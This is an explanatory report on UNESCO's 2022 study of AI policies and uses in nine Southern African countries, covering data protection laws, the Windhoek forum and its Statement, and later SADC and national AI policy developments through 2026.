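# UNESCO's 2022 Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa

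## What is the study, and how was it made?

UNESCO's *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* (2022) is an 89-page research report on the governance and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in nine countries: Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published it through its regional office in Harare, Zimbabwe. In September 2022, UNESCO and the Namibian government held a forum on AI in Windhoek for the same nine countries. This account draws on a library catalogue record, which reproduces the table of contents and a passage from the introduction, and on other writers' descriptions of the study, not on the full text.

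### UNESCO in Southern Africa

UNESCO opened its Harare office in 1986 to work on education, mainly higher education. The office has handled all of UNESCO's programmes in the nine countries since 2014, according to PreventionWeb's profile of it, *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organisation*. Its presence varies by country. UNESCO's *Annual Report 2024* describes six countries where the office has only project staff or projects and relies on the national commissions for UNESCO.

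The office is also UNESCO's point of contact with the Southern African Development Community (SADC), an intergovernmental organisation that promotes economic growth, regional integration and security. SADC began in 1980 as a conference for coordinating development and took its present form in 1992. The study covers nine of the 16 states that UNESCO counts as SADC members. It has no country sections on Angola, Comoros, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mauritius, Seychelles or Tanzania. The nine are the same countries that SADC (2021) lists as the Harare office's territory, so the study's scope appears to follow the office's administrative boundary. This leaves out Mauritius, one of the SADC states with a national AI strategy.

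UNESCO's wider work on AI centres on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. States follow it voluntarily, but *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, 2024) explains that UNESCO regards such texts as carrying great authority and intends them to shape national law. The Recommendation sets out broad values, principles derived from them, and actions for governments, some of them quite specific. For example, governments should set out a procedure for assessing the ethical impact of AI in public authorities, and responsibility for what an AI system does must always rest with a person or a legal entity such as a company.

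The study defines AI broadly, including both systems that learn patterns from data and systems that apply rules written by people. Some fairly ordinary software in a bank or a ministry could count under this definition, so whether a country "already uses AI" depends on how the term is defined.

### Authors and purpose

The catalogue record names no authors. Plantinga and colleagues' 2024 paper lists ten in its bibliography: K. Shilongo, M. Gaffley, P. Plantinga, R. Adams, N. Olorunju, O. Mudongo, Z. Schroeder, P. Chanthalangsy, I. Khodeli and L. Xu. Three of the ten also wrote the 2024 paper, which lists Paul Plantinga at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African research body; Kristophina Shilongo at the Mozilla Foundation in Namibia; and Oarabile Mudongo at Consumers International in Botswana. Any of them may have worked elsewhere in 2022.

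Two undated sources describe Rachel Adams's roles. APRI's event programme, *AI in Africa Key Concerns and Considerations*, lists her as principal researcher at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI* lists her as leader of that project at the HSRC. The same observatory paid for the 2024 paper through a Canadian development grant to Research ICT Africa. So at least part of the team came from a fairly small circle of Southern African researchers on technology policy. The affiliations of the other six are unclear, and the citation does not show which of the ten, if any, were UNESCO staff.

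The study's citation includes the document code HAR/SHS/2022/2. HAR stands for Harare and SHS for Social and Human Sciences, a UNESCO sector. The code of the Recommendation, UNESCO's global standard on AI ethics, also begins with SHS, which suggests that the sector responsible for the Recommendation also contributed to the regional study.

In the introduction, UNESCO describes the study as a broad review meant to start public discussion and policy dialogue about the social, political and ethical consequences of AI, as well as the technical ones. UNESCO also wanted to provide evidence that many sectors in Southern Africa were already using AI, to counter "the narrative that the ethics of AI is still premature to be discussed" by people in the region.

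This aim requires little evidence in one respect, because a handful of documented systems is enough to disprove the claim that there is no AI in the region to worry about. A search for examples will usually find some, but finding out how common such systems were, how well they worked or whom they affected would take a different kind of inquiry.

A government can accept that banks and clinics use AI and still think a focus on AI is premature because electricity, internet access or basic data protection should come first. The *AI Report on Southern Africa*, from the Media Institute of Southern Africa, records that participants in the institute's focus groups in Zimbabwe and South Africa asked whether AI should even be the conversation while much of the continent struggles to get online. UNESCO's evidence of AI use is relevant to that argument but can't settle it, because the disagreement is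 over priorities.

### Structure

The introduction divides the analysis into four parts: a map of regulation and policy, an analysis of AI applications, a discussion of ethical risks based on the first two parts, and recommendations. The table of contents instead places the ethical risks at the end of the chapter on applications. Each end page below is inferred from where the next part begins.

| Part of the study | Pages | Contents |
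|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 8–12 | Aims and outline |
| AI regulatory and policy mapping | 13–50 | The nine countries one by one; Africa and SADC; keyword frequency in policy and legislation |
| Use case analysis of AI applications | 51–65 | Four sectors (education, labour, climate and the environment, health and social well-being), then the ethical risks |
| Key recommendations and opportunities | 66–69 | Recommendations |
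| Annexure A | 70–75 | Methodology |
| Annexure B | 76–77 | Search strategy for the policy mapping |
| Bibliography | 78–89 | References |

The policy mapping chapter is 38 pages long, more than twice the length of the material on applications and ethical risks combined. But it covers each country in only a few pages, because it also includes the regional section and the keyword count. The recommendations take up four pages.

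The study sorts laws by country and applications by sector. This makes sense because a statute belongs to one state, while a diagnostic tool or a learning app may operate in several. But a reader who wants to compare Malawi's laws with the AI systems in use there must first collect the systems from the sector sections.

The study's sectors are similar to the Recommendation's policy areas. "Health and social well-being" is a title in both, and the sections on labour and the environment have close counterparts in the Recommendation. Finance and agriculture have no section, although MISA counts both, along with health care, among the sectors with the most AI applications in Southern Africa. Examples from either could still appear under other headings, such as a farming tool under climate change or a banking chatbot under labour.

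### Mapping policy and counting words

A policy map like this has to cover much more than laws about AI. Where a country has no such law, the rules that apply to an AI system are spread across statutes on personal data, electronic transactions, consumer protection and discrimination. Plantinga and colleagues cite the study as an example of research into how existing law applies to AI. They also argue that governments often overlook the powers they already have and treat AI as more exceptional than it is, which leads to duplicate regulators and heavier dependence on consultants.

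The study sets out its procedure in the two annexes. A 2024 paper that shares three authors with it describes in detail how researchers do this sort of mapping, though the study's procedure may have been different. The paper covered twelve African countries, including seven of the study's nine (all but Eswatini and Lesotho). Its team did desk research, searching the websites of ministries and regulators, databases of legislation such as the International Labour Organization's, and the open internet for each country. They then searched the documents for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence to decide which to keep, and read the remaining texts closely to see what each passage meant in context.

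The Landscape Study does not cover court decisions, the internal policies of government departments, or whether written policies were being carried out. These limits are reasonable for a desk study, but they mean that it describes written rules, so a country with a strong data protection act and no working regulator would look fairly good in it.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers used the keyword search to find what to read. The UNESCO study has a section on keyword frequency, which measures how often certain terms occur in a country's policies and laws. Such a count shows whether officials have begun to write about AI and in which documents. Anyone with the same texts and word list can repeat it, and a second count some years later would show whether the vocabulary had spread.

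Its weakness is that word frequency does not measure legal force. In an invented example, Country A has a 30-page data protection act that never mentions artificial intelligence. One section forbids banks to refuse a loan by automated decision (one made by a computer system without human involvement) unless the customer can ask a person to review it. Country B has no such act, but its 120-page digital strategy uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" 60 times, always in promises to promote it.

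Counting that phrase gives A zero and B 60, yet only A offers any remedy to a customer whom the software has turned down. Refining the count helps, but may not correct the ranking. Suppose the researchers also count the word "automated", which appears three times in A's act and never in B's strategy, and then adjust for length. A now scores 0.1 hits per page and B scores 0.5, so B still scores five times as high despite lacking the protection.

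Mozambique legislates in Portuguese, so an English word list would miss its laws unless the list or the texts were translated, and legal terms rarely have a single fixed translation. A low score can mean that a country has no rules, that its rules use other words, or that the search didn't include the right document. Somebody has to read the laws to find out which, and a reader of the study would look for that in the country sections.

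### The Windhoek forum

The Southern Africa sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence (SARFAI) met in Windhoek, Namibia, from 7 to 9 September 2022. UNESCO organised it with the Namibian government, with the Ministry of Higher Education, Technology and Innovation leading for the government. Its theme was "Towards a development-oriented sustainable and ethical use of artificial intelligence".

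UNESCO had held an earlier, larger-scale meeting in December 2018 at Benguérir, Morocco, where about 150 participants took stock of AI across Africa, according to the survey *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024). The organisers aimed the Windhoek meeting at a single region, the nine countries covered by the Harare office. *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence*, an announcement in the Namibian newspaper New Era, adds that other SADC members could attend as observers, and Petrus's *Namibia to host artificial intelligence forum* reports that every African Union country was invited.

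The forum opened on the Wednesday as planned. Siririka (2022), in *Minister wants AI solutions for economic growth*, describes a programme of exchanges between senior technical officials and ministers on governance and standards, training, inclusion and partnerships, with side events aimed partly at young people. Ministers of science and of information technology attended, as did AI specialists, business leaders and civil society groups. MISA notes that participants also discussed two instruments for putting the Recommendation into practice: ethical impact assessments of AI systems, and readiness assessments, in which UNESCO reviews whether a state is equipped to adopt AI ethically. The forum produced the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa.

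Namibia's higher education minister, Itah Kandjii-Murangi, asked at the opening whether the region had the right technology for its problems, from food shortages to youth unemployment. The Namibia Economist's *Kandjii-Murangi says Africa should look at how AI can power blue, green* reports that she also asked whether the AI in use carried biases and inequities. In asking this, she assumed that AI was already in use in the region, which UNESCO had set out to prove in the study.

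It is unclear whether delegates had the study at the forum. Petrus gives one purpose of the forum as "a mapping of the development and use of AI in the sub-region", which nearly describes the study but does not name it. Neither the announcements nor the press reports from Windhoek mention it. The catalogue record and the citation by Plantinga and colleagues both date the study to 2022 without a month, so it could have been used to prepare for the forum or have appeared afterwards.

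## What laws and uses of AI did the nine countries have around 2022?

UNESCO's researchers identified no use of AI in the public sector of Botswana or Lesotho, according to *A Glimpse into Botswana's AI Readiness Landscape* (Shonhe and Kolobe, 2023), which cites the study's executive summary. The paper also credits the study with finding that AI was spreading across Africa with little regulation to guide its use or protect human rights. The account below of the nine countries' laws and AI systems comes from other sources.

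The finding on Botswana is open to doubt. Shonhe and Kolobe list one public-sector system, the "Safe City" network of surveillance cameras that the government set up in Gaborone and Francistown with the Chinese company Huawei. They suggest that UNESCO found nothing because Botswana's government publishes so little online. Another possible reason is that policing falls outside the study's four fields of use. UNESCO's team probably knew of the cameras, because Shonhe and Kolobe's source is a 2021 paper by O. Mudongo, one of the study's ten authors.

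### The nine countries compared

None of the nine countries had a law on AI or a national AI strategy in June 2022, according to ALT Advisory's *AI Governance in Africa* (2022). ALT Advisory, a South African research firm, looked for six signs of AI governance in every African country and counted only what it could confirm from public documents or news reports. It found that six of the nine had data protection laws that gave people rights over automated decisions.

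| Country | Data protection law in 2022 | Rights over automated decisions | AI readiness rank, 2022 (of 181) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Act of 2018 | Yes | 98 |
| Eswatini | Act of 2022 | Yes | 161 |
| Lesotho | Act of 2012 | Yes | 160 |
| Malawi | Bill only | No | 165 |
| Mozambique | None | No | 170 |
| Namibia | Draft reported | No | 115 |
| South Africa | Act of 2013 | Yes | 68 |
| Zambia | Act of 2021 | Yes | 146 |
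| Zimbabwe | Act of 2021 | Yes | 148 |

The second column follows *The Digital Rights Landscape in Southern Africa* (2022), by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. ALT Advisory's staff drafted that report too, so its agreement with the third column is not independent confirmation.

Which countries had AI strategies is less certain than ALT Advisory's table suggests. Shonhe and Kolobe list Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the countries that had launched or at least drafted one. In an earlier UNESCO survey, 13 of 32 African governments said they had launched a strategy, but ALT Advisory could find only four strategies in Africa. It concluded that many policies were either unfinished or not public.

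The ranks come from the Government AI Readiness Index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that scores how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. *Government AI readiness in the ESARBICA community* (Shonhe, Min and Phuti, 2024) lists the 2022 scores, which range from 47.74 out of 100 for South Africa to 22.54 for Mozambique. All nine countries scored zero for "vision", which depends on having an AI strategy.

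A country could rank high without strong legal protection. Namibia ranked third of the nine without a data protection act. Eswatini scored 23.15 for governance and ethics, below Mozambique's 29.36, although of the two only Eswatini had such an act. MISA also reports the index, but it ranks Botswana 110th in its table and 98th in its text. The 98th-place figure matches the 2022 data.

### Botswana, Eswatini and Lesotho

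Botswana's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2014 is a law about online trade that can also apply to AI. Plantinga and colleagues explain that under the act, a contract can arise "by the interaction of an automated message system and a person", or between two such systems. The act also makes people answerable for systems they program to run automatically, unless there is proof that the system failed to execute its programming. For example, a shop whose software offers a customer the wrong price can't simply blame the software. The exception is harder to apply to a system that has learned from data, because it can run exactly as programmed and still produce a result nobody expected.

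The country's Data Protection Act of 2018 earned it full marks for data protection law in the Oxford Insights index. But according to a 2022 World Bank report cited by Shonhe and Kolobe, the communications regulator had not yet set up the rules, structures or enforcement arrangements the act needed to work.

Eswatini's first data protection law dates from 4 March 2022, according to *Recent developments in African data protection laws*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The law therefore had little track record when UNESCO published its study. Eswatini also passed a computer crime act in 2022 that allows and regulates state surveillance of communications.

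Lesotho passed its Data Protection Act in 2012, before any of the other eight countries. Lesotho law also requires a court to approve the interception of communications, although the Centre for Human Rights notes some scope for access without a warrant. ALT Advisory records that the Eswatini and Lesotho acts cover automated decisions but does not discuss their wording.

### Malawi, Mozambique and Namibia

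Malawi had a data protection bill in 2022 but had not passed it into law. Its Digital Government Strategy called for officials who could manage technology suppliers and contracts and check the quality of what the suppliers delivered. Plantinga and colleagues consider this experience relevant to AI because public bodies are unsure how to buy it and suppliers' systems are often opaque.

Malawi already had large collections of personal data. The national registration system, in use since 2017, processes biometric data and is linked to voter, tax, immigration and SIM card records. In 2020, the country's second-largest mobile operator agreed to share anonymised call records with a private company, Cooper/Smith, to support the health ministry's response to Covid-19. Malawi had no data protection act, so the safeguards depended heavily on the agreement between the two companies.

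Mozambique had no data protection act and none of ALT Advisory's other signs of AI governance. However, its electronic transactions law gives legal effect to exchanges between automated systems "even if no person has verified or intervened". Most such laws in the region also let people correct or withdraw a message they have sent, such as an order for ten phones instead of one. This does not help someone whose application the software has rejected.

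Namibia was reportedly still drafting a data protection law. According to ALT Advisory, it and South Africa were the only two of the nine countries with an expert body on AI. Other Namibian rules partly covered these issues. The electronic transactions act lets courts accept electronic evidence and sets out how they should weigh it. A National Consumer Protection Policy targets unfair and deceptive practices, and leaves enforcement to each sector's regulators with support from a central office. The policy could apply to an AI system that misled bank customers, but it was a plan for a legal framework that the government was still developing.

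### South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) requires an organisation that makes a decision about someone using software alone to let that person make representations about it, and to give them "sufficient information about the underlying logic" to do so. The country's administrative justice law also gives people a right to written reasons when an administrative decision harms their rights, whether or not an official used a computer.

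MISA contradicts itself on South African policy, saying in one passage that the government launched a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and in another that the country has no national AI framework, only a broader strategy for the "fourth industrial revolution" that was still in development. The second version fits both ALT Advisory's finding and the index's zero for vision. South Africa did have a presidential commission on new technologies, which reported in January 2020, and an AI institute, which a minister launched in November 2022.

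Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 has one of the clearer rules on human review. It restricts decisions with legal or similar effects that are based solely on automatic processing. Organisations that use such processing must protect people's rights, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act, which the government gazetted in March 2022, makes the telecommunications regulator the data protection authority. MISA notes that the act does not mention AI, but ALT Advisory counts it among the laws that give people rights over automated decisions. According to ALT Advisory, Zimbabwe was the only one of the nine countries to make AI a priority in its national development plan. In its technology policy for 2021–2025, the government promised a legal framework for AI in education, health and business.

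### A loan refused by software

An invented case illustrates the Zambian rule. Mutale earns 6,000 kwacha a month and sends 2,000 to her mother. She applies for a loan on her phone. The bank's software wrongly counts the transfers as repayments on another loan and calculates that she can't afford more debt. It rejects her application within seconds, without any employee seeing it.

The software used Mutale's personal data and made the decision alone. The rule applies only if the refusal also has a legal or similar effect on her. The bank might dispute that, though being denied credit is a serious consequence. If the rule applies, Mutale can ask for a person to look at her case, and she can explain the transfers and contest the refusal. The bank must give her a real chance to correct the mistake, but it doesn't have to lend to her.

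Mutale can only correct an error she knows about, so POPIA's rule on the logic of a decision matters. If she lived in South Africa, she could ask how the software reached its answer and might learn that it treats regular transfers as debt.

Small changes to the case would weaken Mutale's position. If a loan officer glanced at the software's score and clicked "refuse", the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated. If the software instead used anonymous figures to choose districts where the bank would stop offering loans, Mutale still couldn't borrow, but nobody would have used her personal data to make a decision about her.

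Lenders and their suppliers can also divide up the work so that nobody appears to have made an automated decision. South Africa's Information Regulator approved a code of conduct for credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. In the code, the bureaus' association says its members "do not provide decisions or even the basis for a decision on credit". Plantinga and colleagues note that the code doesn't cover how automated decisions relate to profiling.

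### Uses in the study's four fields

MISA's report, which MISA Malawi's *Now available AI report on Southern Africa* (2024) announced in March, has the fullest set of regional examples. It groups them under the study's four headings, in the same order, but never cites the study. Shonhe and Kolobe cite UNESCO's study and a UN trade report for the point that poor digital infrastructure limits new entrants' market share and technical expertise. MISA makes the same point in similar words and cites the trade report but not UNESCO. MISA may have used UNESCO's study, or the two reports may have used the same source, so MISA's examples can't be treated as UNESCO's findings.

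**Health.** MISA describes Corona AI, a project in Lesotho that uses AI to search existing medicines and foods for properties that might help against viruses. UNESCO found no public-sector uses of AI there, but MISA doesn't describe Corona AI as a government service, so the two reports don't conflict. In Botswana, researchers used AI to work out which groups most needed scarce Covid-19 vaccines, and neural networks to study infant mortality and HIV treatment coverage. Shonhe and Kolobe found far more research of this kind than working products.

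**Climate and environment.** WildTrack uses image-based AI for wildlife conservation in Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Its developers refined it using local rangers' knowledge. Researchers in Botswana have predicted crop yields with neural networks to help farmers plan for a changing climate. Another team built a phone app that recognises Southern African mammals for tourists visiting small reserves without rangers.

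**Education.** Ambani, a South African application, adapts lessons to a pupil's needs and first language. Foondamate delivers selected online material using little data, which helps pupils who can't afford much internet access. In Namibia, some private schools were using YYeni, a chatbot that offers personal tuition, and its founders planned a trial in government schools. MISA calls for strict protection of children's data but doesn't report whether any of these tools improved learning.

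**Labour.** MISA expects AI to both create and destroy jobs, but its main example, a chatbot called Proto AICX that central banks use to answer customers in several languages, doesn't measure either effect. MISA prints this example twice, first listing the central banks of Namibia, Malawi, South Africa and Zambia, then adding Botswana's. If the second list is right, Botswana had another public-sector use of AI, though MISA doesn't say when it began.

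MISA reports that in a late 2023 survey of Zambian journalists, 60% were using AI tools, 74% had received no AI training and 85% of newsrooms had no AI policy. Commercial banks had also adopted chatbots by then, including Absa and Stanbic in Botswana and Steward Bank in Zimbabwe.

### Surveillance and unrepresentative data

Facial recognition raises risks that don't fit well into the four fields. Shonhe and Kolobe quote Mudongo's 2021 finding that Botswana had no code of practice for cameras in public places, and that facial recognition was in use there without guidelines for reconciling public safety with privacy.

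Media and civil society groups reported that Zimbabwe's government had signed a contract with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a mass facial recognition programme. The plans included airports, railways, bus stations and a national database of faces. It is unclear how much of this the government built, and ALT Advisory refers only to an "alleged rollout". But the legal safeguards were weak. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique were the only three of the nine countries where the law did not require a judge to approve the interception of communications.

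The opposite problem affects people about whom computer systems hold little data. The Centre for Human Rights cites an estimate that 9.3% of people in rural Malawi had internet access, compared with 40.7% in towns. A system trained on online activity there would overrepresent townspeople. MISA raises a similar concern about South Africa, where many people have little or no digital footprint.

AI products can also handle local languages poorly. At a 2023 meeting in Johannesburg, MISA's participants asked Google's AI assistant whether it could speak Shona, one of Zimbabwe's main languages. It replied that it could, but Shona speakers in the room found mistakes in its basic phrases, including the one it gave for "goodbye". Tests in other regional languages had similar results. This was an informal check of one product and is weak evidence about later models. A right to human review does not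 prevent this kind of harm, because it applies only after a system has made a decision about someone.

### How far existing law goes

Evidence from the nine countries supports much of Plantinga and colleagues' point that governments overlook powers they already have. None had a confirmed AI strategy, but six gave people rights over automated decisions, and laws on electronic transactions already addressed responsibility for automated systems. Plantinga and colleagues do not argue against all new AI rules, and they find it hard to say how much special treatment AI deserves.

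They also concede that the usual data protection rule covers only personal data and decisions, a gap that Mutale's bank could exploit. They did not examine enforcement, where other researchers found serious problems. South Africa's parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but the whole act took effect only in 2021, and the regulator's own members complained that it lacked money and staff. The Centre for Human Rights found that some of the region's data protection laws did not set up proper oversight or adequate remedies.

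However, weak enforcement is not a good reason to prefer a new AI law. Botswana had yet to get a regulator working for its 2018 act, and a new law would probably have needed the same kind of regulator. Malawi, Mozambique and Namibia could have given a borrower who was refused a loan most of Mutale's rights by passing a data protection act without any provisions on AI.

Facial recognition is a harder case for the argument. Botswana had had a data protection act for three years when Mudongo reported that its cameras still operated without guidelines. A general rule about personal data does not settle where the police may place cameras, whose faces they may search for or how long they may keep the images. Botswana needed specific rules on those points, whether or not it had a national AI strategy.

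## What did the study and the Windhoek Statement recommend, and what followed?

It is unclear what UNESCO advised in the study's four pages of recommendations. The catalogue record gives only the title that UNESCO used in the introduction, "Key Opportunities and Recommendations". Shonhe and Kolobe cite the study, as do Plantinga and colleagues, but neither team describes its recommendations. More information is available about the Windhoek Statement, which came out of the forum in September 2022.

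### The Windhoek Statement

The fullest summary of the Statement is in CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article from a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya. The forum's participants wanted data governance and AI development in the region to reflect local values and conditions. They recommended that governments update their laws, for example by passing data protection acts to cover the personal data that goes into making and using AI. They also called for:

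- investment to close gaps in internet access
- innovation hubs where people could learn AI skills
- stronger teaching of science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics
- wider participation in developing technology.

The advice on data protection was directly relevant to Malawi, Mozambique and Namibia, which had no data protection act in 2022. It is also the easiest recommendation to check, because it is clear whether a parliament has passed an act. CIPIT mentions no deadlines, budgets or targets for any of the recommendations. Without them, a government could open a single innovation hub and say it had done what the forum asked.

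MISA adds that the Statement included a call for a Southern African framework to coordinate how countries apply UNESCO's Recommendation. MISA lists seven co-hosts of the forum that accepted the Statement: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It doesn't explain why Eswatini and Lesotho are missing, although New Era had announced the forum as a meeting for all nine countries. The two governments may have objected, stayed away or simply not been co-hosts.

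No available account of the Statement mentions the Landscape Study, though UNESCO's regional office was involved in both. Even close similarities between the two texts would be weak evidence that the forum's participants had used the study. UNESCO's Recommendation already covered data policy and education, so the ideas in both texts could have come from there.

### SADC's guidelines on AI ethics

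According to MISA, the seven governments and Mauritius agreed to send the Statement to a 2023 meeting of SADC ministers for discussion and acceptance. The ministers responsible for education, training, science, technology and innovation met in Kinshasa on 23 June 2023. SADC (2023) reports that they commended UNESCO and Namibia for organising the forum. It describes the Statement but doesn't record that the ministers accepted it.

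The ministers did take a decision on the subject, according to *Solidarity Statement* (Kateera, 2025), a speech to the SADC Parliamentary Forum, which brings together members of the region's parliaments. Judith Kateera, a deputy executive secretary of SADC, said that "Decision 6" instructed the SADC secretariat to work with UNESCO and regional experts on regional guidelines on the ethics of AI and a regional programme of action. SADC's 2023 report doesn't mention this decision, but Kateera was a senior official of the body that had to carry it out.

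Eswatini and Lesotho sent ministers or other representatives to the Kinshasa meeting, where SADC took up the subject. South Africa had accepted the Statement but is not on SADC's attendance list.

Two years later, on 2 June 2025, Kateera said only that work on the guidelines and the programme had "already commenced". The same committee of ministers met again on 20 June, where her colleague N’Tumba (2025), in *Remarks by Deputy Executive Secretary for Regional Integration*, described draft frameworks for higher education and vocational training, a five-year strategy for research computing and a proposed centre on science policy. She did not mention AI guidelines, though the ministers had other documents that may have covered them. There is no report that SADC had finished or adopted the guidelines by late 2026.

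### A regional AI policy and a model law

In the same speech, Kateera said the secretariat was "planning to embark on" a regional model policy and regulatory framework for AI. She wanted it to fit global standards and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, and to give the region a common approach.

A year later, the project was still at an early stage. *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026), published by Zimbabwe's Daily News on 26 June, reports that SADC "has begun developing" a regional strategy and regulatory framework. SADC held a ministerial round table in Bulawayo on 25 June on air transport and on using AI to make infrastructure withstand climate change, according to allAfrica's *SADC Pushes for Liberalised Air Transport and Climate-Resilient Infrastructure* (2026). ITWeb's *Southern Africa advances AI governance* describes what appears to be the same meeting.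 It reports that ministers also reviewed progress on AI governance and that the secretariat was still working on the framework.

The "model policy" of 2025 became a "strategy" in the 2026 reports. Both versions include a regulatory framework, so this is probably the same project under a new name. The change could still matter to a small ministry, because a model policy gives officials a text they can adapt, while a regional strategy may only set out what SADC hopes to achieve.

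The SADC Parliamentary Forum has a separate draft model law on AI to guide parliaments as they write their own. ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation* reports that delegates encouraged the forum to finish it. They also supported consultations on a regional regulatory framework, which the secretariat was planning or already developing.

SADC governments were also discussing common rules for data. At a 2026 workshop in Harare, organised with UNESCO, the World Bank and others, delegates from South Africa, Comoros, Eswatini and Botswana warned that AI depends on secure, fair and reliable data. They also said that weak local infrastructure leaves African countries dependent on systems developed elsewhere, according to ITWeb's *SADC puts spotlight on AI data governance*.

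Southern Africa therefore had at least three regional texts on AI in preparation: ethics guidelines, a strategy with a regulatory framework, and a model law. They could complement one another, with the guidelines setting out principles and the model law putting them into legal language. But different bodies were responsible for them, and a government waiting for regional advice could not know which text would come first or whether the texts would be consistent.

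### Readiness assessments in six countries

UNESCO itself acted faster, launching a pilot project in 2023 to carry out readiness assessments in Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. All six had accepted the Windhoek Statement. The pilot did not include Eswatini, Lesotho or Zambia, although Zambia had also accepted the Statement.

A readiness assessment examines a country under five headings: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. The resulting report describes the current situation and recommends what the government should do next.

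UNESCO had finished the reports on Mozambique and South Africa by the end of 2024, according to *A Year of Transformation*, its regional office's annual report. It expected to finish those on Namibia and Zimbabwe by the end of March 2025, and those on Botswana and Malawi by the end of June. Kateera told the parliamentarians in early June that all six projects had "already been undertaken", which may have been slightly premature for the last two. ITWeb reports that Malawi's was complete by mid-2026.

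According to the brief published summaries of the first two reports, UNESCO found that Mozambique was in the early stages of adopting AI and was working towards rules in line with the Recommendation. South Africa had no national AI strategy, and the 2020 report of its presidential commission had guided much of its digital policy.

Participants had discussed readiness assessments in Windhoek, and UNESCO started the pilot within about 15 months of the forum. But UNESCO had developed the method to accompany its global Recommendation, so it might have assessed these countries even without the forum or the Statement.

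In Lesotho, UNESCO and the information ministry were instead discussing a framework of the digital and AI skills civil servants need, a much narrower project than a readiness assessment.

### National policies in late 2026

In 2022, none of the nine countries had a confirmed AI strategy. Their positions have since diverged, but none is reported to have passed a general AI law. The table gives the latest available policy information, some of which is more than a year old.

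| Country | AI strategy or policy | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Being drafted (October 2025) | Act of 2024, replacing that of 2018 |
| Eswatini | None released (October 2025) | Act of 2022 |
| Lesotho | Unclear | Act of 2012 |
| Malawi | Unclear; readiness assessment complete (mid-2026) | Act of 2024 |
| Mozambique | Working towards a framework (end of 2024) | None in 2022; later position unclear |
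| Namibia | Strategy being drafted (2026) | Bill only (2026) |
| South Africa | New draft due before cabinet by March 2027 | Act of 2013 |
| Zambia | In early rollout (October 2025) | Act of 2021 |
| Zimbabwe | Plan for 2026–2030; cabinet approved an AI charter (November 2026) | Act of 2021 |

The October 2025 entries come from *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025), which scored 20 African countries on criteria such as funding, legal backing and monitoring. It found that discussions in Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe were still largely conceptual and scattered across ministries. Progress at that stage often depended on donors or universities rather than government money, which made timetables uncertain.

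Zambia was further ahead, although it had not taken part in UNESCO's pilot. Shehu and Onunwa cite it as an example of what a smaller economy can achieve by starting early and giving institutions a clear focus. South Africa had finished its assessment by the end of 2024 but still has no AI policy. An assessment can help a government decide what to do, but these two cases suggest that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a policy into use.

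South Africa had published a draft AI policy by April 2026, when Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's Draft national AI policy*, called its publication a turning point for organisations that develop or use AI. By September, the draft had collapsed and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, was explaining what had gone wrong. The headline of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) quotes him, which suggests that the problem lay in the draft's references.

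Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and that the public can comment only after that. A final policy therefore looks unlikely before well into 2027. Meanwhile, South Africans can use POPIA's existing rules on automated decisions.

Zimbabwe has moved quickly since Shehu and Onunwa placed it among the countries still drafting. In November 2026, its cabinet approved a National AI Charter, a set of ethical principles to guide the country's 2026–2030 plan (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Such principles don't normally give people rights they can enforce in court, so Zimbabweans would still have to rely on the data protection act to challenge an automated decision.

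### Namibia's readiness assessment

Namibia hosted the Windhoek forum, so its government had more reason than most to act on the Statement. Separately, a national task force on the "fourth industrial revolution" reported in 2022 that the country had too little digital infrastructure, too few skilled workers and no clear policies for new technology. The task force recommended a national AI institute to coordinate research, recruit experts and encourage the use of AI.

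In 2023, officials and other interested groups met to discuss how Namibia should apply UNESCO's Recommendation. Ndhikwa, reporting for the Namibian broadcaster NBC, wrote that the Windhoek Statement had "paved the way" for a roadmap on the country's priorities for ethical AI. This is the most direct evidence that the Statement influenced national policy, though it comes from one journalist's summary.

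The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), a state body that coordinates research, then carried out the readiness assessment with UNESCO and the education ministry. Future Media News reports that Japan was also a partner. UNESCO published the results in 2025.

One of the main findings was that no single body was clearly in charge. According to CIPIT's summary, responsibilities are spread across the information ministry, the communications regulator, the education ministry, the NCRST and the prime minister's office. The founders of the YYeni tutoring chatbot had been planning a trial in government schools, which could involve several of these bodies. The education ministry would have to decide whether the chatbot suited the curriculum, while the information ministry is responsible for digital policy. Neither would have a data protection act setting out how the company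 could use pupils' questions and answers.

Many schools could not have joined such a trial anyway, because only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools (65.4%) had an internet connection in 2023. 3G mobile coverage was much higher, at 92.7%, but electricity remained a problem in remote areas, according to Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*.

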